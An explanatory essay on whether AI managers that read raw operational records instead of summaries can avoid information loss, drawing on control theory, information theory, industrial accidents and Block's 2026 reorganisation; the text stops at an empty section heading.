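# Can AI managers avoid information loss by reading raw operational data instead of summaries?

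## Why managers receive summaries and what summaries lose

In a large organisation, the people who make the main decisions rarely see the events they are deciding about. An operator notes a fault, a supervisor counts the week's faults, a plant manager reports a rate, and an executive reads one figure in a column of plants. Each step involves aggregation, which is replacing many records with fewer, as an average, a count, a rating or a written summary. Aggregation is usually lossy, meaning nobody can recover the original records from the summary. Raw signals are the log lines, messages, transactions and sensor readings that exist before anyone selects or condenses them.

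An AI manager is an AI system that directs, allocates or supervises the work of people or other AI systems. It can read text far faster than a person, so some writers expect it to read raw operational data instead of summaries, and perhaps to make the layers of management that write them unnecessary. This is the bandwidth argument. Whether it holds depends on why summaries exist and where information is lost between an event and a decision. Safety engineers have useful terms for describing that path, and there is an information-theoretic limit on what any reader can learn at the end of it.

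### Controllers and process models

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) to explain how accidents happen. STAMP treats safety as a matter of control, whereas older models trace accidents to a chain of failures in which one broken part leads to the next. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole department, sends commands to a process to keep it within safe limits and gets feedback about what the process is doing. Most controllers have another controller above them. In an aviation example from Leveson and Thomas's handbook for practising engineers (2018), the aircraft's automation controls the physical systems, the flight crew controls the automation, and air traffic control instructs the crew. Commands go down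 this hierarchy and feedback goes up. Leveson extends the hierarchy through company management to regulators and legislatures, and calls the whole of it the safety control structure.

Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby: a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to find out the process's state, and a model of the process. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the current and desired temperatures, while air traffic control needs a model with many variables. Every controller uses its process model to choose commands, and feedback keeps the model up to date.

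A decision can therefore be unsafe even when every part works. When the legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded during the descent, their touchdown sensors gave a false signal. Engineers could have expected this noise, but nobody had put it into the software requirements. The program registered a landing and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. At a chemical plant in England, programmers had instructions to make the computer respond to any fault by sounding an alarm and leaving every control where it was. A warning of low oil in a gearbox arrived just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise. The computer held the water at its low rate, the reactor overheated, and its contents vented into the air. The computer's process model did not cover conditions in which leaving the controls unchanged was dangerous.

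An outdated process model can do as much damage as a wrong one. Leveson (2011) points out in *Engineering a Safer World* that measuring residual chlorine in a public water supply gives a quick hint of contamination, while laboratory analysis of samples is more accurate but slower. A manager who relied only on the laboratory might learn of contamination after people had already drunk the water.

Managers are controllers in this sense too. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know the condition of the safety equipment, how well trained the workforce is and how closely people follow the safety rules. In Leveson's comparison, the parent company's chief executive has a much less detailed model of each refinery but needs a broader model of all of them together. Leveson considers this a normal part of the job. But she also accepts the basic principle of systems theory that no control system performs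 better than its measuring channel, and for an executive that channel consists largely of status reports, risk assessments and incident reports. She cites a study by Kjellan that compared safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. The quality of the safety information system distinguished the two groups more than any other factor except top management's concern for safety.

Lintern and Kugler (2017), in *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, object to the picture of an organisation as a stack of control loops. They argue that it makes the exchanges between levels too formal, and that no prior analysis of hazards can anticipate everything. They want to add what the organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call mindfulness, a continuous alertness to subtle and changing detail. This is sound advice for running a plant, but it makes the problem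 of summaries worse, because people tend to cut subtle detail first when they condense a report.

### Attention, span of control and layers

The most obvious reason managers receive summaries is that they have limited time to read and listen. According to the political economist Anthony Downs, as reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6*, the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can effectively hear from in a given period. A manager who wants to hear from more people therefore needs shorter messages from each of them.

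A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. In Gallup surveys, the American average was 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier (Harter, 2026, *Span of Control*). The median manager has five or six direct reports, but the 13% of managers with 25 or more raise the average.

The number of levels needed to manage a given number of workers depends on the span, which is the number of people each manager can handle. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives the relation as n = log_s N + 1, where N is the number of workers, s is the span and n is the number of levels, counting the workers as one level. A hundred workers need three levels with a span of ten and four with a span of five. For 10,000 workers, a span of twelve gives five levels and a span of six gives seven.

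Even a few layers of management greatly reduce how much information reaches the top. Suppose a company has 10,000 workers, every manager has ten direct reports, and every manager can read the same amount in a week. There are then 1,000 first-line managers and three levels above them. Because each manager above the first line has ten reports to read, each report can be only a tenth as long as what its writer read. The chief executive therefore reads one word for every thousand that the first-line managers read in total. This reduction occurs even if everyone in the company is honest and competent.

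In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson built a theory of firm size on this constraint, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote at length. Williamson argued that when a firm adds a layer, the person at the top directs more but knows less about each part, and so "trades off breadth for depth". Copying errors add to the loss. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a drawing along a chain. After eighteen people had each copied the previous person's version, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat. If a fraction α of the content survives each handover, then α^(n−1) survives a chain of n levels. At 95% per handover, five levels keep about 81% and seven keep about 74%. Two other economists, Marris and Mueller, argued that the errors add up instead of compounding, but this makes little difference at rates like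 these, since the loss over seven levels would be 30% instead of 26%.

A manager with five subordinates has more time for each than a manager with ten, but narrower spans also create more handovers between layers. Firms have to weigh the closer attention against the extra handovers. Hierarchies also take time to reach decisions, and *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models the choice of span as a balance between managers' wages and the cost of slow decisions.

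Bartlett's experiments are only a loose guide to office reporting, where people pass on written figures and can often check the original. A figure can pass through seven levels unchanged. Aggregation loses information in a different way, even when every figure is copied perfectly.

### Ten sites, one average

Suppose a company has ten sites that each inspect 100 items a month. In March, every site passes 98 of them. In April, nine sites pass all 100 and the tenth passes 80. In both months, 980 of the 1,000 items pass, so the company average is 98%.

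In April, one site is failing one in five items and someone should go there, but an executive who receives only the average has the same process model as in March and no reason to act differently. March and April are the extremes of the 10,015,005 ways that twenty failures can be distributed across ten sites, all of which give an average of 98%.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory has a general result about such cases, the data processing inequality. Let X be the fact a manager would like to know, Y the records, and Z the summary. Write I(X;Y) for the mutual information between X and Y, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowledge of Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, in the strict sense that whoever produces the summary works from the records alone. Then

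I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

In words, the summary cannot carry more information about the fact than the records do. The proof is short. There are two ways to split up what the records and the summary together reveal about X, and they must agree:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information about X that the summary adds for someone who already has the records. It is zero because the summary was made only from the records. The term I(X;Y|Z) is the information about X that the records add for someone who already has the summary. It cannot be negative, which gives the inequality, and it equals the information lost in summarizing.

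In the ten-site company, let X be the answer to the question "is this a March or an April?", with both answers equally likely. The ten site rates, Y, determine the answer, so I(X;Y) is one bit. The average, Z, is 98% in both cases, so I(X;Z) is zero. The summary has lost the whole bit, and no analysis of the average alone can recover it.

The same inequality applies one step earlier, between the event and the record. If a reader learns about an event only through a record, the reader's conclusions cannot contain more information about the event than the record does. Leveson describes accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and an indicator showed that it had moved when it had not. Engineers had wired the indicator to show that power had reached the valve, and nothing in that circuit measured the valve's position. An operator could not have determined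 the valve's position even by studying every reading from the indicator.

This result has two limits. It applies only if the summary comes from the records alone, and a supervisor who has walked the floor may add something that no record contains. Also, mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract. An executive with an hour to read may well learn more from one page than from the full logs, which is why people write summaries.

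### When a summary loses nothing that matters

Statisticians call a summary a sufficient statistic when it keeps everything relevant to a given question. In the notation above, Z is sufficient for X when I(X;Y|Z) = 0, which means that someone who has the summary would learn nothing more about X from the records. Such a summary may still be lossy, but the lost information does not bear on X.

The company average can be sufficient in this sense. If every failed item costs the same to replace, an accountant who wants the month's replacement bill needs only the total number of failures. But the average doesn't show where to send an inspector. The company could fix this by reporting the lowest site rate beside the average. If someone asks a month later whether the failures cluster on the night shift, though, even the full table of ten site rates is too coarse. The harm a summary does depends on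 which questions come up after someone has chosen what to include.

Leveson describes the same difficulty in control rooms. Operators once stood beside their machines and could hear and feel them. When electrical controls let them work at a distance, designers had to decide in advance what information an operator would need under all conditions. They were unlikely to have provided displays for situations they had not foreseen.

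The space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that NASA's problem database included only the foam strikes that staff had formally declared to be in-flight anomalies. The database therefore couldn't show how often foam was coming off, though such a list may be good enough for tracking problems that managers have already recognised. The board concluded that the practice masked the full extent of the trend. It also described how information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through a hierarchy, and how weak signals sometimes drop out altogether.

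### Three causes of loss

The board compared the loss of Columbia with that of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 and listed signals that had gone missing in both cases. The Space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the list: nobody had analysed the trends, NASA had not obtained certain images, people had not voiced concerns, and information had dropped out of briefings. These all look alike to senior managers, as a gap in the process model, but they have different causes, and a faster reader helps more with some than with others.

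One reason managers receive summaries is that nobody has time to read all the records. NASA's list of critical shuttle components tracked 5,396 hazards and carried 3,233 waivers, which let the shuttle fly with parts whose failure could destroy it. More than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. The board attributed this partly to a lack of vigour, so overload was not the only cause, but it also judged a system of that size exceedingly difficult to manage. A reader with unlimited time could at least have gone through the whole list.

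Information is also lost through the choices of the people who report it. Whoever writes a record or report, or passes it on, decides what to include, which category to use and how to word it. Williamson noted that control loss occurs even when subordinates share their superiors' aims, and more so when they do not. A committee that reviewed NASA's risk management after Challenger found that the written reasons for keeping critical components in service seemed slanted towards proving the design safe, and sometimes ignored significant evidence to the contrary. Someone who read every one of those documents in full would still have got a slanted account, unless unaltered test data survived to check it against.

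The remaining cause is that some information is never recorded. Either no instrument measured it, or the people who knew it never wrote it down, as has happened with warnings before several major accidents. Examples include the images that NASA did not obtain and the concerns that engineers kept to themselves. More time to read would not help in these cases, because there is no document to read.

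## The argument that AI managers can read everything

Several writers now expect companies to hand management to AI systems that can read almost without limit, and conclude that managers will then stop depending on summaries. The starting point of this argument is sound, because the data processing inequality implies that a manager who reads the records begins with at least as much information as one who reads a summary of them.

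Access to the records also lets a manager ask questions that nobody planned for. In the ten-site company, a manager who had the full inspection log, with the time of each inspection, could check in seconds whether failures cluster on the night shift. A spreadsheet can do this with tidy data, and language models can do it with messages, meeting transcripts and handwritten fault notes, which until recently a person had to read.

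### An automated Google

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a version of Google in which AI systems do every job. Sundar Pichai, the human chief executive, attends key meetings but otherwise learns about the company from "filtered reports and dashboards". He cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees, hundreds of products and millions of customers. An AI chief executive's bandwidth would be "capped only by the number of TPUs" it ran on (TPUs are Google's own AI chips). Copies of this AI would replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's code and answer every customer's message.

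A human chief executive reads only a tiny fraction of what first-line managers read, but the firm Patel describes could buy more chips to let its central AI read a larger share. He thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for its central AI, because a single strategic insight might be worth billions.

If 30,000 copies each read a small part of the records, each copy still knows only its own part, much as 30,000 middle managers do now. Patel therefore proposes merging, in which a central AI, "mega-Sundar", absorbs what all the copies have learned. It might do so through written summaries (which would bring back the original problem of losing information), by exchanging the models' internal numerical representations, or by editing its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", and no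 conflicts of interest, since every manager is a copy of the same AI. The essay offers analogies for merging, such as Tesla's driving software learning from millions of drivers, but no example of models passing a whole company's knowledge between them intact.

Patel says he is 25% confident that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and he is describing future systems that can do basically anything a human can. He also expects the information gap between the AI workforce and shareholders to be worse than today's, because the AIs would know everything about the company while shareholders would know no more than they do now. Shareholders would still need reports and would be even less able to check them.

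### A world model in place of middle managers

Jack Dorsey runs Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App. In March 2026, he and Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia published *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, a plan for a company without permanent middle management. They describe hierarchy as a way of routing information. A Roman legion grouped soldiers into tents of eight, centuries of eighty, cohorts of 480 and a legion of about 5,000. At each level, a commander gathered information from below and passed decisions down. Dorsey and Botha argue that large companies still work this way because nobody has found a powerful enough alternative. They cite the software company Valve, whose flat structure proved hard to extend beyond a few hundred people, and the music service Spotify, which moved back towards conventional management as it grew.

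Their replacement is a "world model" of the company, which AI builds and keeps up to date. It would cover what people are building, what is blocking them, where resources are going and what is working. In Leveson's terms this is a process model, and it would be available to everyone instead of being spread across several layers of managers. Block's employees work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, designs and code already leave machine-readable written records. In an ordinary company, a manager collects the same information by asking people and relays it up and down the chain.

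A second world model would cover customers. Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world", because people may lie in surveys but a payment is a fact. Block sees the buyer's side of many transactions through Cash App and the seller's side through Square. In one of their examples, the system detects that a restaurant is about to run short of cash before a seasonal dip, puts together a short-term loan and offers it before the owner looks for one, without a product manager having decided to build that offer. If the system cannot put together something a customer needs, the failure shows the company what to build next.

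The argument from honest payments applies only to the customer model. The company model relies on what employees write about their own work, and Dorsey and Botha give no comparable reason to think employees describe it honestly.

They also keep more of management than the talk of replacing hierarchy suggests. Their company has three roles. Individual contributors build and run the systems. "Directly responsible individuals" each own a problem, such as the loss of merchants in one market segment, for perhaps 90 days, and can draw people and resources from other teams. Player-coaches do technical work while also developing the people around them. People would still set priorities, allocate resources and look after staff, as managers do now, while the world model would take over the reporting.

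Dorsey and Botha also want people to handle ethical decisions, new situations and anything the system cannot perceive, such as trust or the mood in a room. "A world model that can't touch the world is just a database," they write. They expect a difficult transition in which parts of the plan will probably break.

### A formal model of centralisation

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no single mind could hold all the knowledge an economy uses, so decisions should stay with people on the spot. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) ask whether powerful AI changes that conclusion. Their paper is the most careful version of the argument that AI managers can read everything, because it states conditions under which central control is better.

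The argument uses the property rights theory of the firm, which concerns who should own what when contracts cannot cover every eventuality. For example, suppose a chain of cafés has a headquarters and N local managers. Each café combines a shop with the knowledge of how to run it well in that neighbourhood. The managers must decide how much effort to put into tasks such as learning local tastes, and no contract can specify that effort. Headquarters and the managers bargain over the profits afterwards. Managers who own their shops can threaten to carry on alone, so they expect to keep more of the return on their effort and have more reason to make it. Central ownership weakens this incentive but lets headquarters run the cafés as one system.

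Besides N, three quantities decide which effect is larger:

- K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process in time to use it. It cannot exceed N.
- λ, the coordination gain, is the factor by which running cafés jointly multiplies the return on effort. If λ is 1, there is no gain.
- α, local autonomy, is the share of the ordinary return that a manager could earn alone, without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

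When a manager works with headquarters on one café, the ordinary return on a little extra effort is v. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the profits by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined the business. In half of those orders, the manager joins before headquarters and contributes αv if the manager owns the café, or nothing otherwise. In the orders where the manager joins last, the result is the same under either kind of ownership, so they don't affect the comparison.

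In the remaining orders, a fraction Φ = (N−1)/(2(N+1)) of the total, the manager joins a business that already includes headquarters. The manager's contribution is v if managers own their cafés. If headquarters owns them all, it is λv for each café that headquarters can process and zero for each one that it cannot. With N identical managers, the totals are

KΦλv under central ownership, and

NΦv + ½Nαv under local ownership.

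The central total is larger when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)).

Whenever this holds, λK also exceeds N, which is enough to strengthen headquarters' own incentive to invest. Central ownership then produces more value overall.

Suppose there are 20 cafés and α is 0.2, so a manager working alone could earn a fifth of the ordinary return. If headquarters can process five cafés (K = 5), the threshold for λ is about 4.9. Coordination would have to make effort nearly five times as productive, which is hard to imagine in a chain of cafés. At K = 10 the threshold is 2.4, and at K = 20 it is 1.2, so a gain of a little over a fifth would be enough. The formula expresses the bandwidth argument, since the better choice changes only because headquarters can process more.

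Centralising is better whenever λ is above the threshold. It might still be better below the threshold if, for example, headquarters contributes something especially valuable.

The steep fall from 4.9 to 1.2 also depends on assuming that a café that headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing in the orders that count. In practice, such a café would probably go on selling coffee. If it kept its ordinary return v, the same steps would give a threshold of 1 + (N/K) × α(N+1)/(N−1), which is about 1.9 at K = 5 and still 1.2 at K = 20. Extra capacity would still favour the centre, but by much less.

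K is also a simple count, so headquarters either processes a café or doesn't. The model can't represent a headquarters that reads all of a café's records but misunderstands them. It shows what would follow if an AI could process everything, but it doesn't establish whether an AI can do so.

### Moving knowledge and processing it

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig distinguish two effects of AI. It turns local knowledge into data that a company can move, and it lets headquarters process more data. The bandwidth argument tends to treat these as a single change. The formula with K assumes that the knowledge has already become movable.

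They also show that if the managers' knowledge stays in their heads, local ownership always produces more value, however large the coordination gain is. Suppose headquarters owns two cafés and is working with the manager of one. The other café is of no use to them without its own manager's knowledge, so headquarters gains nothing from owning both, while the managers lose the incentive that ownership gave them. Even an AI that could process data from all 20 cafés would be in the same position if the knowledge that mattered had never reached it.

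Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make much more knowledge movable. It can digitise old records, learn the habits of skilled workers from transcripts and other traces of their work, and find unknown patterns. Hayek's shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but they argue that Walmart's sales data can now reverse that advantage. They also expect capacity to grow, citing models that take in hundreds of pages or more at once, faster computation, and search tools that find the relevant records in very large collections. Progress on capacity need not bring equal progress on movable knowledge, because a company can rent a better model in an afternoon but may take years to get its fitters to write down how they work.

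In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that knowledge can move in the other direction just as well. In a franchise, much of the unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, in areas like marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already sets out the local work. An AI that brought headquarters' skills to a restaurant owner would let the owner forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. In the model, this is a rise in α. With 20 cafés, full processing capacity and α equal to 1, the threshold for λ rises from 1.2 to 2.1, and far fewer businesses would exceed it.

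Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but they expect central decision-making to prevail wherever local units depend heavily on one another. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large λ and α are in real businesses, which neither side measures. Goldfarb's objection is about who will make decisions. It isn't an objection to machine reading itself, since an AI that advises the restaurant owner also needs good records. Dorsey and Botha's plan combines central and local decision-making, with a central model of the company that lets people at the edge act without waiting for instructions.

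Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list further exceptions. People are still often better at reading faces and voices, and machines may fail on rare cases that have left little data. A distant controller can be too slow when a decision has to happen in milliseconds. The law may also require a human to decide, or people may prefer it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the cases where local or human judgement is better to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though being able to read more data would not remove a legal requirement.

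### Cookies and discount stores

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain of cookie shops, as evidence that centralisation follows when information can move. In the 1980s, the company's headquarters ran an expert system that used live forecasts of customer traffic to work out when each shop should mix dough and bake, which varieties to promote, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields described the shop manager's responsibility as "to execute the plan – not to plan".

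Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. In 1987 it began to link every store to its headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, through what was then the largest private satellite network in the United States. Headquarters could see the sales of each product in each store as they happened. By 1991 a system called Retail Link was generating restocking orders for individual stores and sharing live data with suppliers. Central managers, instead of store managers, decided what each store would stock and how much.

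These are good examples of decisions moving to the centre once the facts behind them could be sent there. But neither company needed a machine that could read prose such as memos. A till produces short records in a standard form, the same decision comes up every day, and the company soon finds out whether it ordered too much. The systems also aggregated heavily. To reorder cookies, headquarters needs to know roughly how many each shop sells at each time of day, and a table of counts is close to a sufficient statistic for that question. The bandwidth argument is more ambitious because it covers messages, incident reports and other untidy records, and questions that nobody chose in advance.

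Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' market share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%, and they cite research linking concentration across industries to spending on information technology. They say only that the evidence is consistent with their theory. Market share is an indirect measure of who makes decisions inside a firm, and it can rise for many other reasons.

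The closest thing to an AI manager in their evidence is Project Vend, in which Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small shop in 2025. The shop didn't make a profit, and the model made some absurdly bad choices. Today's models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### Block since the job cuts

Block is the most prominent company to have reorganised around the argument. In February 2026 Dorsey announced that it would cut its staff by more than 40%, from over 10,000 to fewer than 6,000. He wrote in a letter to shareholders that a much smaller team with the company's AI tools "can do more and do it better" (Fortune, 2026). His essay with Botha came out the following month.

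It is not clear how much of the cut was due to AI. Block had grown from 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to almost 13,000 four years later, and had already made large layoffs in 2024 and 2025. Futurism's *Block Bloat* quotes Block's former head of communications, who thought the reorganisation looked like ordinary cost management. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, denied that the cuts were about bloat. *Is Block's Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (Bersin, 2026) mentions Business Insider's interviews with seven employees, none of whom was clear about how the transformation would happen.

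The figures that Block and the press have since published cover output per person, engineering quality and speed, and profit.

The expected rise in Block's output per person comes partly from having fewer employees. In a March interview with Ahuja, Fortune (2026) reported that gross profit per employee was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. A 40% cut in staff raises any per-employee figure by two thirds if the total stays the same. The 19% growth in gross profit that Block forecast in May accounts for the rest.

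The engineering figures are more relevant. Block reported in the shareholder letter attached to its *Form 8-K* (2026) that by mid-April each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to its live software as in January. One of its AI tools, Builderbot, was making 15% of the changes almost on its own, with people deciding only whether to release them. Incidents after a software change were more than 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier.

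These are measured results, but they do not isolate the effect of the reorganisation. Dorsey announced the cuts on 26 February, so about two thirds of the first quarter came before them, and Block credits the fall in incidents to a wider push for reliability as well as to AI. The average number of changes per engineer can also rise because the least productive engineers have left, or because people and tools split their work into smaller pieces. The results also concern only software, where the raw records are unusually complete because every change to the code leaves an exact trace, unlike a sales meeting or a dispute with a supplier.

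On Block's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, an analyst asked what evidence would show that the reorganisation was on track. Dorsey said the biggest proof was how fast Block was releasing products. He also mentioned an increasingly cohesive "context and memory" for the whole company, the closest he came to mentioning the world model, but gave no measure of it. His main example was Buzz, a workspace for people and AI agents that Block had released in July. According to PYMNTS's *Dorsey's Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026), agents join Buzz as members and the system logs every action under the agent's own identity. That should at least make AI agents' work easier to trace than most human work.

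In the first quarter, Block made an operating loss of $172 million under standard accounting rules, but a record profit of $728 million on its own adjusted measure. In the third quarter, its gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.2 billion. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), reports that spending on product development fell 11% over the same period. Higher gross profit alongside lower development spending fits Dorsey's claim that a smaller team can keep the business growing.

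But it does not show that the team succeeded because AI had replaced its managers' reports. *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) attributes the quarter's 92% rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App, where consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, Reuters, 2026) also credits Cash App, along with steady consumer spending.

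Block began cutting jobs again on 4 November, this time in customer operations, risk operations and training content. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays Business Insider's reporting, notes that in February Dorsey had called repeated rounds of cuts destructive to morale and trust. The internal message about the new cuts referred to better tools for routine tasks but did not mention AI. By then Block was also selling its internal AI tools to other companies through its Builderlab platform, so it had a commercial interest in persuading them that its approach works.

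None of these figures shows whether the people making decisions at Block now know more about the company than they did when managers briefed them, which is the most important claim here. A direct test would follow a sample of problems from when they first appeared in the records, and compare how many reached someone who could act, and how quickly, before and after the change. Ahuja's own remarks suggest that supplying AI with information is still a work in progress. *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in October Ahuja predicted that AI agents would appear on companies' organisation charts and added that they "need more context".

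### Six premises

Patel relies mostly on chips, Dorsey and Botha on written traces of work, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on both movable knowledge and processing capacity. For an AI manager to do without other people's summaries and lose nothing, all of the following must be true of the facts that a decision depends on:

1. The facts are in the records. Dorsey and Botha count on remote work for this, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig on AI's ability to turn local knowledge into data.
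2. The records are candid. The people and systems that made them did not leave out or disguise what matters.
3. The AI manager can read the records at a bearable cost, in both money and time.
4. It notices what matters in them, even if that is one odd line among millions of ordinary ones.
5. It understands what it has noticed. The software on the Mars Polar Lander received the signal from the landing legs perfectly well, and took it for a touchdown.
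6. It can combine what it has understood with everything else it knows, without new loss. If many copies share the reading, this includes passing on what each has learned.

Only the third premise is about bandwidth in the ordinary sense. More chips may help with noticing, understanding and combining facts, but not with missing facts or slanted records. Losses at each step also compound, as copying errors do in Williamson's account of hierarchy. If each premise held for nine facts in ten, and the failures were unrelated, only about 53% of the facts would reach the decision.

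That would refute the claim that the loss disappears, but it would not mean that AI managers are worse than human ones. In a human hierarchy, facts pass through the same six steps, and each layer also condenses them again. An AI manager could therefore miss a lot of information and still have more of it than the executive it replaced.

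## What never becomes a record

Often the relevant facts are not in the records at all, and by the data processing inequality, AI cannot recover them by reading more of the records. Facts go missing for several reasons, and AI can do more about some of these than others.

### Things no instrument measures

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let out excess pressure and then stuck. The indicator light did not measure the valve's position, and it misled the operators into assuming that the valve had closed. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor's cooling system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of its capacity, and the core suffered severe damage.

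The light was there because the valve had stuck open a year earlier. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* lists the lack of a valve position indicator among the accident's root causes.

The operators also misjudged how much water surrounded the core. They relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. A high level there normally meant that the system had plenty of water. During the accident the level rose even though water was escaping, so the operators cut the flow from the emergency pumps from about 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Steam then formed in the reactor and pushed more water into the tank, which kept the level high.

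Sometimes nobody installs an instrument because nobody believes the danger exists. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. Designers and operators believed that the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them.

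### Things people notice but do not report

In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it, causing an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes eight earlier incidents in the system that disposed of liquid and vapour from the same unit. Three were not in any BP database, and BP had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

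Managers knew staff were withholding information. A business plan dated eight days before the explosion listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" among the site's main risks. Staff also had reason to think reporting was pointless, because by the end of 2004 the site had completed only a third of the actions from its own incident investigations.

Texas City was not unusual in this. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 American studies of workers who had been hurt or made ill by their jobs, and found that between 20% and 91% had not reported it. The range is wide partly because the studies measured different things. The 91% comes from a survey of 2,639 nursing-home workers and refers to low back pain for which they had not claimed workers' compensation, the insurance for injuries at work.

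In the 13 studies that asked workers about reporting to management, the share who had not reported ranged from 20% to 74%. The lowest figure comes from a survey of 1,020 apprentice carpenters, and the highest from a survey of 171 cleaners about symptoms such as coughs and rashes from chemicals. For needlestick injuries, the share was 51% among 699 surgeons in training, who presumably understood the risk of infection, and 29% in a later survey of 7,395 surgical trainees.

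Nearly all of these studies collected data at a single point in time, usually by questionnaire, so they depend on workers' memories. But the workers told researchers about injuries they had not reported to their employers. Their reasons for not reporting included fear, the time it took, not knowing how, and a belief that the injury was minor or part of the job.

Severe injuries were more likely to be recorded. In Rosenman's survey of 1,598 Michigan workers, which Kyung and colleagues include, 74% of those with diagnosed strain injuries had not filed a compensation claim, compared with 25% of those who had missed more than a week of work. A manager who reads every claim therefore sees proportionally more serious cases and fewer of the minor ones that might have given an early warning.

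### Knowledge that stays in people's heads

Hayek's examples of local knowledge were mostly facts that someone could have stated, such as a lorry about to travel half empty, or surplus stock that a firm could draw on if supplies failed. They stayed local because they were too numerous and changed too quickly to send to a central planner. Satellite tracking and stock-control software now record many such facts.

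The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone can recognise a face without being able to explain how. Such knowledge is the core of tacit knowledge, which also includes the many things people could put into words but never do.

At Texas City, some of this ordinary working knowledge was lost between two shifts. The night operator who had begun filling the tower did not speak to the day operator who took over. The night shift's logbook entry was "ISOM: Packed raff with raff", meaning that they had filled the equipment with raffinate, the liquid the unit processed. The entry did not include which steps they had completed or what remained to do.

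A colleague then gave the day operator instructions by phone and radio. The operator understood that he should not send the heavier product to storage because the tanks were full. The colleague thought he had given a different instruction, which would have let the heavier product out. Nobody wrote down either version, so an AI manager reading the logbook would have known no more than the day operator did.

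### Data that disappear before anyone reads them

Equipment can fail to record facts during an emergency. More than 100 alarms went off in the early minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. The printer that logged them fell over two hours behind and at one point jammed, losing part of the record. Several instruments also went off their scales, so they no longer showed how far conditions were from normal.

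Companies discard data on purpose too. A busy website emits a great deal of telemetry, meaning the logs, measurements and request traces that a running system produces, and engineers often keep only a random sample of the traces. If they keep a fraction q, the chance that a fault that occurs k times leaves no trace in the sample is

(1 − q)^k.

If engineers keep 1% of traces, a fault that affects 50 requests has about a 60% chance of being missed entirely. The same sample may be adequate for estimating the average response time over millions of requests. Engineers can also choose to keep every trace that contains an error, but this only helps with faults that the software recognises as errors. An AI manager could ask for a larger sample in future, but it couldn't recover what the company has already deleted.

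### People outside the system

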